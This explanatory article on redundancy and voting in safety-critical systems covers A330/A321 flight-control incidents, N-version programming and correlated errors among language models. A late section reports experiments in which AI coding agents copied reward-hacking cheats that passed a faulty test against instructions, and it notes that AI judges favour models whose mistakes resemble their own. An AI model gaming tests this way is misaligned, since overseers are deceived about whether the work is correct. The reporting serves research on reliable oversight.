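On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief wrong values, or spikes. About two minutes later, the flight-control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended 650 feet, and the movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. According to the ATSB, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39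 received hospital treatment. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The important spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers lower the nose.

For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three units' values. The designers made an exception for the angle of attack because sensor 1 was on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways, the two right-hand sensors could both be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the left-hand one. The computers therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and needed other rules to keep out a bad value. The ATSB sets them out as follows:

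1. Every 40 milliseconds, the computer compared all three values with the middle one.
2. If they were close together, it used the average of values 1 and 2, and limited how quickly this average could change.
3. If value 1 or 2 was too far from the middle value, the computer held the last valid average for 1.2 seconds and ignored the current values of both.
4. If any value stayed too far away for more than one second, the computer excluded that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. If it had excluded unit 1 or 2, it used the average of the other two after the hold.
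5. If it had not excluded a unit, it accepted the average of values 1 and 2 at the end of the hold. For this one sample, it did not limit the change or compare the values with the middle one. It then returned to step 2.

These rules worked for a sudden permanent jump, a steady drift and a single spike. Step 5 relied on the spike being over by the end of the hold. A further spike during the hold did not start a new hold, so if it was still present when the 1.2-second hold ended, the computer accepted it.

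Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation. The table follows the values it used. The third unit worked normally throughout.

| Time since the start of the first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (average) |
| First spike, less than 1 second long | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
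| 1.2 seconds, during the second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° (unchecked average) |
| Until about 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After the second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Gradual return to 2.3° |

The rate limit, which normally kept out sudden errors, slowed the return to the correct angle. Two protective functions responded to the high value and together moved the elevators by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

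The standard method, taking the middle value, would have given a reading near 2.3 degrees throughout. The designers had replaced it to deal with sideslip, but the replacement introduced a new weakness. A more serious sensor fault would also have done less harm, because the computer would have excluded unit 1 and averaged the other two if the first spike had lasted more than a second.

The aircraft's other safeguard, which compared each computer's command unit with its monitor unit, removed working computers from their roles. The two units sampled the data at different times, so they ended the hold at different moments and calculated different elevator positions. Computer 1 therefore lost control of the elevators and its role as master, the computer that calculates the orders for all the others. Computer 3 became master but shut down within seconds for a similar reason, which left computer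 2 in charge. Computer 2 used the same algorithm and was still receiving data from the faulty air data unit 1, and it commanded the second pitch-down.

The unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. It marked its inertial data, such as the aircraft's pitch, as invalid, but sent the spikes in its air data as valid. Its built-in tests did not check for this kind of error.

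Eight days after the accident, Airbus instructed crews to switch off any air data unit that showed the same symptoms. It later redesigned the algorithm, as described in ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. The new version still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it has no 1.2-second hold. It adds consistency checks across the three values and monitors each one for oscillation. If it finds a problem, it excludes the unit's air data for the rest of the flight, so repeated short spikes can now get a unit excluded.

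In the early 1990s, peer review, a safety assessment, testing and simulation had failed to reveal the weakness. ATSB (2011) found that this work had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes. After the accident, Airbus examined how the size, length and frequency of spikes could affect each measurement on the A330 and A340. It changed several other algorithms as a result, and reviewed the algorithms on the A320 and A380.

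### China Airlines flight 202: three working computers that shut down

On 14 June 2020, a China Airlines A330 landed on a wet runway at Songshan Airport in Taipei with 87 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network. About four seconds after touchdown, all three primary flight-control computers shut down. The spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft, had begun to rise but then retracted. The thrust reversers and automatic brakes didn't work either. Both pilots pressed the brake pedals as hard as they could, and the aircraft stopped 30 feet before the end of the runway with nobody hurt.

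AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* reproduces the findings of the Taiwan Transportation Safety Board, which traced the shutdown to the comparison between the command and monitor units. At touchdown, the computers switched from the rules for steering in the air to those for steering on the ground as the pilot was using the rudder pedals. The time gap between the two units in computer 1 happened to be large, so their rudder orders differed by more than the threshold and the computer shut down. Computers 2 and 3 took over in turn, but the gaps between their units were also large, so they shut down too. A workshop later examined computer 1 and found no fault.

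Each computer worked as a self-checking pair. Shutting down after a mismatch is reasonable when other computers can take over, but it doesn't help if the same situation stops all of them. The spoilers needed at least one working primary computer, the automatic brakes needed two, and the reversers needed a signal from computer 1 or 3. The control surfaces still responded because the aircraft switched to a simpler control mode that didn't require the primary computers.

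Before landing, the crew had calculated that the aircraft would stop with 362 feet of runway left if the automatic brakes were on their low setting. The investigators concluded that with a later touchdown or a worse runway surface, the aircraft could have overrun the runway even if the pilots had braked fully as soon as they noticed the failure.

In *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels (2021) classifies the incident as a Byzantine fault, in which different receivers get different values from the same source. The two units did use different input values, but this could happen without any sensor or computer malfunctioning, because two units that read a changing signal at different times get different values.

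*Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, has since required airlines to install new primary-computer software on listed A330-941s, a newer version of the aircraft, by October 2026. The directive doesn't name the flight that led to it, but it describes the same shutdown at touchdown, lost functions and cause.

### What the failures have in common, and how rare they are

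On all three aircraft, a small difference in timing became a large difference in output when the software switched from one rule to another. This happened at the roll switch on the AFTI/F-16, at the end of the 1.2-second hold on the Qantas flight, and at the change from air to ground steering in Taipei. Airbus and General Dynamics had deliberately left their computers unsynchronised. The ATSB lists this among the A330's protections, since sampling data at different times made its monitoring more robust, but the same design choice contributed to false alarms.

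Redundancy management also tends to treat a lasting disagreement as a sign that something is broken. In Taipei and on flight 44 nothing was broken, so excluding a channel only removed a working part. On both A330s, control then passed to a computer that applied the same rules in the same situation, so the extra computers offered little protection against this common-cause failure, which came from the arbitration rules.

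The formula for triple modular redundancy describes a different danger, in which two channels fail independently. Rushby summarises a 1988 NASA workshop that listed the causes of failure in flight-control systems. The list recorded multiple independent faults as never observed, single points of failure as sometimes observed, and "domino" failures, in which one failure leads to the next, as the most common type, though with a question mark. The three incidents were chosen because the arbiter failed, so they cannot show how often arbiters fail, but the workshop's list supports the view that independent channel failures are not the main problem in practice.

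According to the ATSB, the weakness in the angle-of-attack algorithm caused a pitch-down on only one flight in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The certification rules allowed a "hazardous" effect, the category for this accident, up to once in 10 million flight hours, so the observed rate was acceptable. But an estimate based on one event is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 5 million hours to one in 1.1 billion, and a rate of one in 5 million would have exceeded the limit.

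Flight hours are also a weak test of how an arbiter handles a particular fault, because the fault is absent for nearly all of them. The ATSB knew of three flights on which an air data unit had sent spikes of this kind, and the aircraft pitched down on one of them. Most of the 28 million hours show that the arbiter works well when the sensors are healthy or fail in more ordinary ways. This is valuable, because an arbiter that often excluded healthy sensors would also be dangerous, but it is little evidence of how the arbiter handles unusual patterns of bad data.

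The record is more informative about the Taipei incident, because every landing involves the switch from air to ground steering. Airbus found no other case of all three computers shutting down at touchdown in 8.7 million flights by A330s and A340s with the same type of rudder control. The count does not show how often one or two computers shut down unnecessarily, which would be better evidence of whether the threshold was well chosen.

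These millions of flights also show that unsynchronised computers can work reliably, even though they caused repeated trouble on the AFTI/F-16. But a good record applies only to the software version that produced it, since a small change can introduce a new failure. Rushby gives the example of HiMAT, a remotely piloted NASA research aircraft. When one part of its redundant radio link failed, the software detected the failure and kept the aircraft flying, as intended, but then failed to lower the landing skids. Engineers traced this to a change in the software's timing that had passed extensive testing. The aircraft landed with its skids retracted and suffered little damage.

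## When the channels agree on a wrong answer

In the three flight-control failures above, the arbiters' rules were at fault. An arbiter with sound rules can still pass on a wrong output, because it only compares the channels with one another. Suppose two of three thermometers are stuck at 15.0 °C in a room at 20.0 °C. An arbiter that picks the middle value will output 15.0 °C, and if its disagreement threshold is below 5 degrees, it will also mark the working thermometer as faulty.

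### Two frozen sensors near Pamplona

Something similar happened on 5 November 2014 to an Airbus A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich with 109 people on board. The main account is still the BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), in which Germany's federal accident investigators reconstruct the flight, partly from Airbus's analysis. The Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, last revised in August 2025, lists no final report among its sources.

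The A321 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to its own air data unit. The flight-control computers compared the three values with their mean and rejected any unit whose value was too far from it. As long as units 1 and 2 passed this check, the computers used only their values and kept unit 3 for comparison.

The events unfolded as follows, in local time:

- **07:56 to 07:57.** About eight minutes after take-off, with the air outside at −35 °C, sensors 1 and 2 froze. Their recorded values stayed at 4.2° and 4.6° for the next hour and a half.
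- **08:03.** The computers lower the nose if the angle of attack exceeds a limit, and this limit falls as the aircraft speeds up. By now it had dropped to 4.2°, which was 0.3° below the angle the computers were using.
- **08:03:52.** The co-pilot switched off the autopilot, and the protection took over at once. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose went from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft descended at 4,000 feet per minute.
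- **About 08:04:37.** The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The nose began to rise.
- **08:04:54.** The computers rejected unit 3, the only one with a working sensor.
- **08:05:20.** The aircraft was stable at about 27,000 feet, but only while the captain held the stick two-thirds of the way back.
- **08:36.** On advice from the airline's technicians, the crew switched off unit 3. Nothing changed, so they switched it on again.
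- **08:59.** The crew switched off unit 2. The aircraft then flew level without constant pulling, and the autopilot worked again.

The descent began 62 seconds before the computers rejected unit 3, so the rejection did not cause it. The computers had not been using that unit's value. They probably rejected it then because the true angle had changed during the dive while the frozen readings had not. If sensor 3 read 1.4°, for example, the mean of the three values would be 3.4°, with the frozen sensors 0.8° and 1.2° away from it and the working one 2.0° away. A value that moves away from a close pair is always about twice as far from the mean as the pair is, so it crosses the threshold first.

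The aircraft's fault display then showed "PH6 AOA3", naming the healthy sensor. The technicians first suggested checking the three angles and, if necessary, switching off unit 3. At 08:52, after reviewing the angles, they wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. A reading that stays constant through a climb, a dive and level flight is good evidence of a stuck sensor, whatever the other sensors read. The computers did not use this evidence when comparing the sensors.

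The computers had already rejected unit 3, which had the working sensor, so switching off unit 2 left them with only one unit, whose sensor was frozen. With so few units, the system changed to a simpler control mode. The remedy worked because this mode lacked the protection that relied on the wrong angle.

A month later, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units in this situation. It warned that even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) later dealt with replacing the sensors. Blocked sensors were a known hazard in this family of aircraft, and an earlier US Department of Transportation rule had given crews an emergency procedure for them.

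In 2008, the same kind of fault had contributed to a crash near Perpignan, France. Before a check flight at the end of a lease, workers rinsed an A320 without properly covering its angle-of-attack sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water got into at least two of them and froze at altitude, leaving sensors 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2° and 3.7°. The crew later slowed the aircraft at about 4,000 feet to test its stall protection, which never activated because both frozen readings showed a normal cruising angle. The third sensor did trigger a stall warning, but the crew could not regain control. *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French investigation agency, records that all seven people on board died. The investigation also listed the crew's lack of training for such flights as a cause.

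The frozen sensors activated the protection unnecessarily near Pamplona and kept it from activating near Perpignan, where the aircraft needed it. In both cases two channels agreed closely, but that was no evidence that they were right.

### Why separately written programs fail together

The three sensors on the A321 were the same model and flew through the same cold air. Engineers try to avoid such common causes of failure by making the channels different, which they call design diversity. Diversity is especially important in software, because identical programs given the same inputs make the same mistakes. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two navigation units running the same software. When a number grew too large for the software to store, the backup unit shut down, the active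 unit shut down just after it for the same reason, and the rocket was lost.

In N-version programming, separate teams write different programs for the same task and a voter merges the results, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

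The programs were individually good, and six of them never failed. But on 1,255 of the inputs, at least two programs failed together, and on two inputs eight did. Independent failures would coincide far less often. Ashmore and colleagues point out that the experiment also found several faults shared by different students' programs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are simply harder than others, so programmers who never speak to each other still tend to fail on the same ones. To express this mathematically, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. One program's overall failure probability is the average of θ over all inputs. On any given input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs:

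Probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance in difficulty between inputs is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their authors worked in complete isolation.

The table shows three cases in which one program always fails on 1% of inputs overall.

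| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance of failing on a hard input | Two given programs both fail | Vote among three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |

In the first row, all inputs are equally hard, so the result matches the TMR formula. In the last row, the failures are concentrated on a few inputs, and the vote is no better than one program. The common-cause fraction describes shared failures with a single number. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, these failures can arise without any shared component, because the programs perform the same task.

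### What diversity still offers

The middle row of the table supports a defence of N-version programming. The vote fails about nine times as often as independence predicts, but it is still more than three times as reliable as one program. So the failure of the independence assumption doesn't show that diversity is useless. Powell, Arlat and colleagues make this point about Knight and Leveson's experiment in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, citing a later analysis of the same data that found a substantial improvement over a single program.

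Eckhardt and Lee also assumed that the same inputs are hard for every team. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that this may not hold when teams use different methods. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If it is negative, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Ashmore and colleagues cite some evidence that methods matter, from a study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website. Programs in different languages were more diverse, partly because programmers make different mistakes in different languages. But the benefit of combining programs shrank as individual programs became more reliable.

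Experiments on more realistic software are rare. In a 1985 experiment, professional programmers built a naval command system of about 8,000 lines that used recovery blocks, the backup routines described earlier. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the recovery blocks dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%. The studies of separately written programs mostly used students or hobbyists, so they may not show how much diversity would add to software from a rigorous aviation process. Powell and colleagues also cite a real system in which diversity raised development costs by 42% to 71%.

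Airbus considered the cost worthwhile. Powell and colleagues describe how four computers of two types, with different processors and manufacturers, can control the A320's pitch. Each type has separate command and monitor software, which makes four different pitch-control programs. This protects against a programming mistake in any one of them but offers little protection against two frozen sensors, since four correct programs that receive the same wrong angle will all lower the nose. Ashmore and colleagues note a similar limit when the specification is wrong, because every team will implement the same error.

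### Shared errors among language models

Combining language models from different companies resembles N-version programming. But developers train these models on much of the same public text, fine-tune them in similar ways, and use similar architectures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests all three as reasons why models make the same mistakes.

The largest early measurement is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option:

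- For 71 models on a leaderboard called HELM, this happened 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picking would give 33%.
- For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time. Random picking would give about 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

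Random picking is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. But shared errors hurt a vote whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

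Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for another problem. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look similar. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

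A similarity score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent ones would. Across 130 models, similarity still rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty explained little of the trend. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's model, which explains why some failures coincide but doesn't predict that better AI models will become more alike.

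A mistake in the answer key could also produce some of this pattern. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this with 15 small models that estimated uncertain quantities. The correlation between two models' average errors on each question was 0.64 to 0.67, using methods that limit the influence of extreme values. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the key's answers, but removing them barely changed the models' errors. Across repeated answers from the same model, errors were almost uncorrelated once the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and run. Eckhardt and Lee assumed this structure, in which answers to any one question are independent but share its difficulty.

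*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures are less alarming than they look, because they partly reflect how uncertain the questions were. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because they share the outcome.

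### Questions that every model gets wrong

If every channel is wrong, no rule that picks one of their answers can help. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often this happens with 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%.

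Chen explains the gap with a version of the hard-input argument. If every model fails on the same small share of questions and the models otherwise fail independently, adding models quickly removes the independent failures but never the shared ones. Developers cannot infer the size of this share from correlations between pairs of models, so they have to measure it directly.

The 5.2% figure is probably too high. Leading models had passed 95% on MATH-500 by early 2025, yet the best model in Chen's test scored only 83.6%. This suggests the automatic grading rejected some correct answers. A wrong or unusual answer in the key would make all 67 models appear to fail that question.

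A second experiment avoids part of this problem by asking the same science questions in two formats. With multiple-choice options, there was almost no question that every model got wrong. Without them, all the models failed on 10 of 79 questions, as graded by a panel of five AI judges. Removing the options may make some questions ambiguous, but it also removes lucky guesses. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models fail together in ordinary use, where they have no list of answers to choose from.

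### Does combining different models help?

Choosing models from different developers does reduce the correlation between their errors, but this may not reduce shared errors by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

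Probability that both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both then accept 9.8% of false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, both accept 6.8%. A more diverse second model is therefore a bad choice if it is much less accurate.

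Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with simple classifiers that use a model's internal states to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

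Other results are more favourable to diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups produced fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine. Most of the gains were small. On MMLU-Pro, for example, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, where the diverse groups also gave slightly fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority. This can still be an improvement, because the arbiter can detect a missing majority but not a wrong one, and a person who reviews only disagreements never sees a shared error.

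An arbiter can expose some shared errors by also asking about the opposite claim. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", exactly one of which is true. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, and the arbiter can tell without knowing the answer. Like the constant readings near Pamplona, the contradiction is evidence that doesn't depend on a majority. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

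A judge model can share the channels' errors too, in which case its verdict partly repeats their mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. For instance, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

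### Channels that can see each other

The sensors near Pamplona froze without influencing each other. AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, often read each other's work, so one agent's error can cause another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special code to get past a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' earlier programs. An automatic check had labelled each of these programs "accepted" if it passed the tests.

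Only 4% of agents cheated when all the work in the record was honest, compared with 94% when the record contained an accepted cheat. If three agents acted independently at these rates, cheats would form a majority in about 0.5% of trios in the first case and 99% in the second. A majority vote would therefore correct occasional cheating, but would almost always approve cheating once the record contained an accepted cheat.

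Agents in that experiment saw whatever their teammates had produced, so other differences between the teams might have contributed to the result. In later experiments, Vaid planted the cheat and varied one condition at a time. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. The starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna was high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

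Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. The record may have shown them how to pass the test, even though it labeled the cheats as rejected. A bad output that an arbiter correctly blocks can therefore still influence the other channels if they can read it.

Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test and do not show how often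 agents copy honest mistakes.

Sharing work can also spread corrections. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. But warnings worked much less well once the automatic check had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. For a system that votes, a simpler precaution is to collect every channel's answer before any channel can see the others' answers.

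## Replicating the arbiter

More varied channels can reduce shared errors, but they do not lower the system's minimum failure rate, because a single arbiter can still turn good outputs into a bad one. One way to lower that rate is to use several arbiters, so that the others can outvote one that fails.

### Three voters between stages

When a computation runs in stages, each stage uses the results of the one before. If a single voter merges the outputs of one stage, its failure gives all three channels of the next stage the same wrong input. With triplicated voters, each channel has its own voter, which reads all three outputs of the previous stage. A failed voter corrupts only the channel it feeds, and the voters after that channel mask the error.

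A voter and the channel it feeds form a lane, which fails if either part fails. With the earlier values of p = 0.01 for a channel and v = 0.001 for a voter:

Lane failure probability = 1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.011

The stage fails if at least two of the three lanes fail. With a lane failure probability of 0.011, the TMR formula gives a stage failure probability of about 0.00036, compared with 0.0013 with one voter and 0.0003 with a perfect one. Triplicating the voter works because a voter failure then becomes a channel failure, which the system can already mask.

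The Saturn V rocket's guidance computer used this arrangement and divided its logic into seven stages. With the illustrative figures above, a seven-stage system would fail with probability 0.009 if each stage had one voter and 0.0025 if each had three.

Voters can also repair a channel. *Reliable Consensus Voting in FPGAs* (Afzaal, 2018), a thesis on programmable chips, describes three circuits that each switch between 0 and 1 at every clock tick. If radiation flips one of them, it stays out of step until someone resets the system, and if a second circuit flips before then, the majority is wrong. If each circuit instead computes its next value from a vote on all three current values, the flipped circuit is back in step after one tick.

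### What still happens only once

Triplicated voters produce three outputs, but the aircraft's single rudder can follow only one. Afzaal calls the voter that turns three outputs into one a reduction voter, and it is a single point of failure. In the seven-stage example, adding it raises the failure probability from 0.0025 to 0.0035. This is still much lower than the 0.009 with seven unreplicated voters, because only one voter can now bring down the system by itself.

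Designers of programmable chips typically send all three outputs off the chip and vote there, using more reliable parts. If the chip has too few pins, the final vote has to happen on the chip. Afzaal designed a voter for this case that checks itself and switches between redundant copies, though all the copies still share one output line. Its calculated reliability, averaged over time, was about 26% higher than an ordinary voter's.

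In a machine, the last vote can be mechanical, one of the kinds Butler lists, with each actuator supplying part of the force. Suppose three equal actuators move a rudder and one pushes the wrong way at full force. The other two overcome it, leaving the force of one actuator in the right direction. This is less than the computers commanded, but feedback control compensates for the difference. No electronic voter has to choose between the channels at this point. Butler still recommends voting at earlier layers. Actuators with their own computers also need to know which channels the system has excluded, so they can ignore those channels.

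The rudder itself remains a single part. NASA's Johnson Space Center allows some simple mechanical systems to do safety-critical work without redundancy, if they meet special requirements and two review bodies approve. Confidence in such a part comes from rigorous design, analysis, testing and inspection.

### One faulty clock, two different times

Three voters that apply the same rule are sure to reach the same result only if they receive the same inputs. An asymmetric (Byzantine) fault breaks this condition because one component sends different values to different receivers.

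Butler gives an example in which three input channels read one sensor and each send their reading to three processors. The two working channels send 176 and 177, but the faulty one sends 207 to the first processor, 7 to the second and 107 to the third. The first processor therefore gets a middle value of 177, while the other two get 176. All three processors are healthy, but an exact-match voter that later compares their outputs will identify the first as faulty. A voter that takes the middle value will not flag any processor at first, but if the fault persists, the processors may drift apart until one exceeds the disagreement threshold.

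*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the same problem with clocks. Computers that vote at scheduled times need clocks that show nearly the same time. Traditionally, each clock read all three and set itself to the middle value. Suppose clock A gains one second an hour and clock B loses one. The faulty clock C always sends A a time later than A's own and B a time earlier than B's own. The table shows how many seconds each reading is ahead of the true time (+) or behind it (−).

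| Hour | A's own time | B's own time | C as read by A | C as read by B | A's middle value | B's middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 | +3 | −3 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | +3 | −3 | +4 | −4 | +3 | −3 |

Each good clock's own time is the middle value, so neither adjusts, and they drift apart by two seconds every hour. If C had sent them both the same time, however wrong, they would have adjusted to the same middle value and stayed together.

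This fault can occur without a malicious component, for example when two receivers register a degraded electrical pulse at slightly different times. Wensley and colleagues also report a proof that no method can reliably synchronise three clocks if one of them can fail in arbitrary ways.

### Why four regions are needed

With four clocks, the system can survive one such failure. In the method that Wensley and colleagues describe, each clock reads every other clock directly and also collects the readings that the others took. It then uses the value that most reports about a clock agree on, or marks that clock as faulty if there is no majority.

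Suppose a fourth clock, D, joins the example, and C sends +2 to A, −2 to B and 0 to D. A, B and D then exchange these readings, so all three have the same three reports about C. No two reports match, so all three drop C and take the middle of the remaining times. With only three clocks, A would have two conflicting reports about C, its own and B's, and could not determine whether C had sent different values or B had passed on a false one.

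Butler lists the general requirements for tolerating f asymmetric faults:

- **3f + 1 fault containment regions.** Each region must keep working correctly whatever goes wrong outside it, so it needs physical separation, electrical isolation and its own power supply.
- **2f + 1 separate paths between the regions.** Even if f paths deliver a false copy of a message, most copies are then still correct.
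- **f + 1 exchanges of each input.** With one fault, the first exchange distributes the value and the second lets the receivers compare what they got.
- **Synchronisation.** The regions must keep time with each other to within a known limit.

Tolerating one fault therefore requires four regions, three paths and two exchanges, and tolerating two faults requires seven regions, five paths and three exchanges. Plain TMR has only three regions, so some single faults can defeat it.

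### SIFT and the 50-gate relay

SIFT was an aircraft computer that SRI International designed for NASA, meant for fuel-saving airliners that would depend on computers for stability. The designers expected each main processor to fail about once in 10,000 hours, but wanted the whole system to fail less than once in a billion hours on ten-hour flights.

In SIFT, each processor does its own voting instead of relying on a separate voter. Several processors, usually three, run each critical task, and each stores the result in its own memory. Any processor that needs the result reads all the copies over different connections and takes the majority value. A processor can write only to its own memory, so a faulty one cannot damage the others' data. If a faulty processor votes wrongly, its next result will probably be wrong, and the processors that read this result will outvote it.

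The processors also record disagreements. A program called the global executive uses these records to decide which unit has failed and to move its tasks elsewhere. This program also runs on several processors and has its results voted on, so no single processor decides which units to exclude.

But the voting software is the same everywhere, so a mistake in it could lead to a common-cause failure, as with the identical arbitration rules on the A330. Wensley and colleagues warn that synchronisation algorithms often contain very subtle errors. Testing could not demonstrate such a low failure rate, so they planned to prove the design correct mathematically. An engineering model was still under construction when they described the design in their 1978 paper.

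A system can tolerate an asymmetric fault without a fourth full computer. According to Butler, Draper Laboratory's Fault-Tolerant Processor combined three processors with three relay circuits of about 50 logic gates each. The relays only passed on messages, but they counted as separate regions because they were electrically isolated. The design had six regions, two more than necessary, and less hardware that could fail than a system of four full processors.

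### AI agents without a central aggregator

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to groups of AI agents. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, present DecentLLMs, a system intended for open networks where some agents may be malicious. In earlier designs, one agent acts as leader and the others vote on its proposal. A faulty leader can force the group to start again, and a mediocre proposal can pass even if another agent has a better answer. DecentLLMs replaces the leader with two groups of agents:

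1. Worker agents answer the question independently.
2. A broadcast protocol ensures that all evaluator agents receive the same answers.
3. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logical consistency, and broadcasts the scores to the other evaluators.
4. Each evaluator combines all the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Like a middle value, it limits the influence of extreme scores.
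5. Each evaluator sends the user the answer with the highest combined score.

Every evaluator is an arbiter, and the user relies on the majority answer. The program that counts their replies for the user is a reduction voter, so the design moves the last vote to the user's side without removing it.

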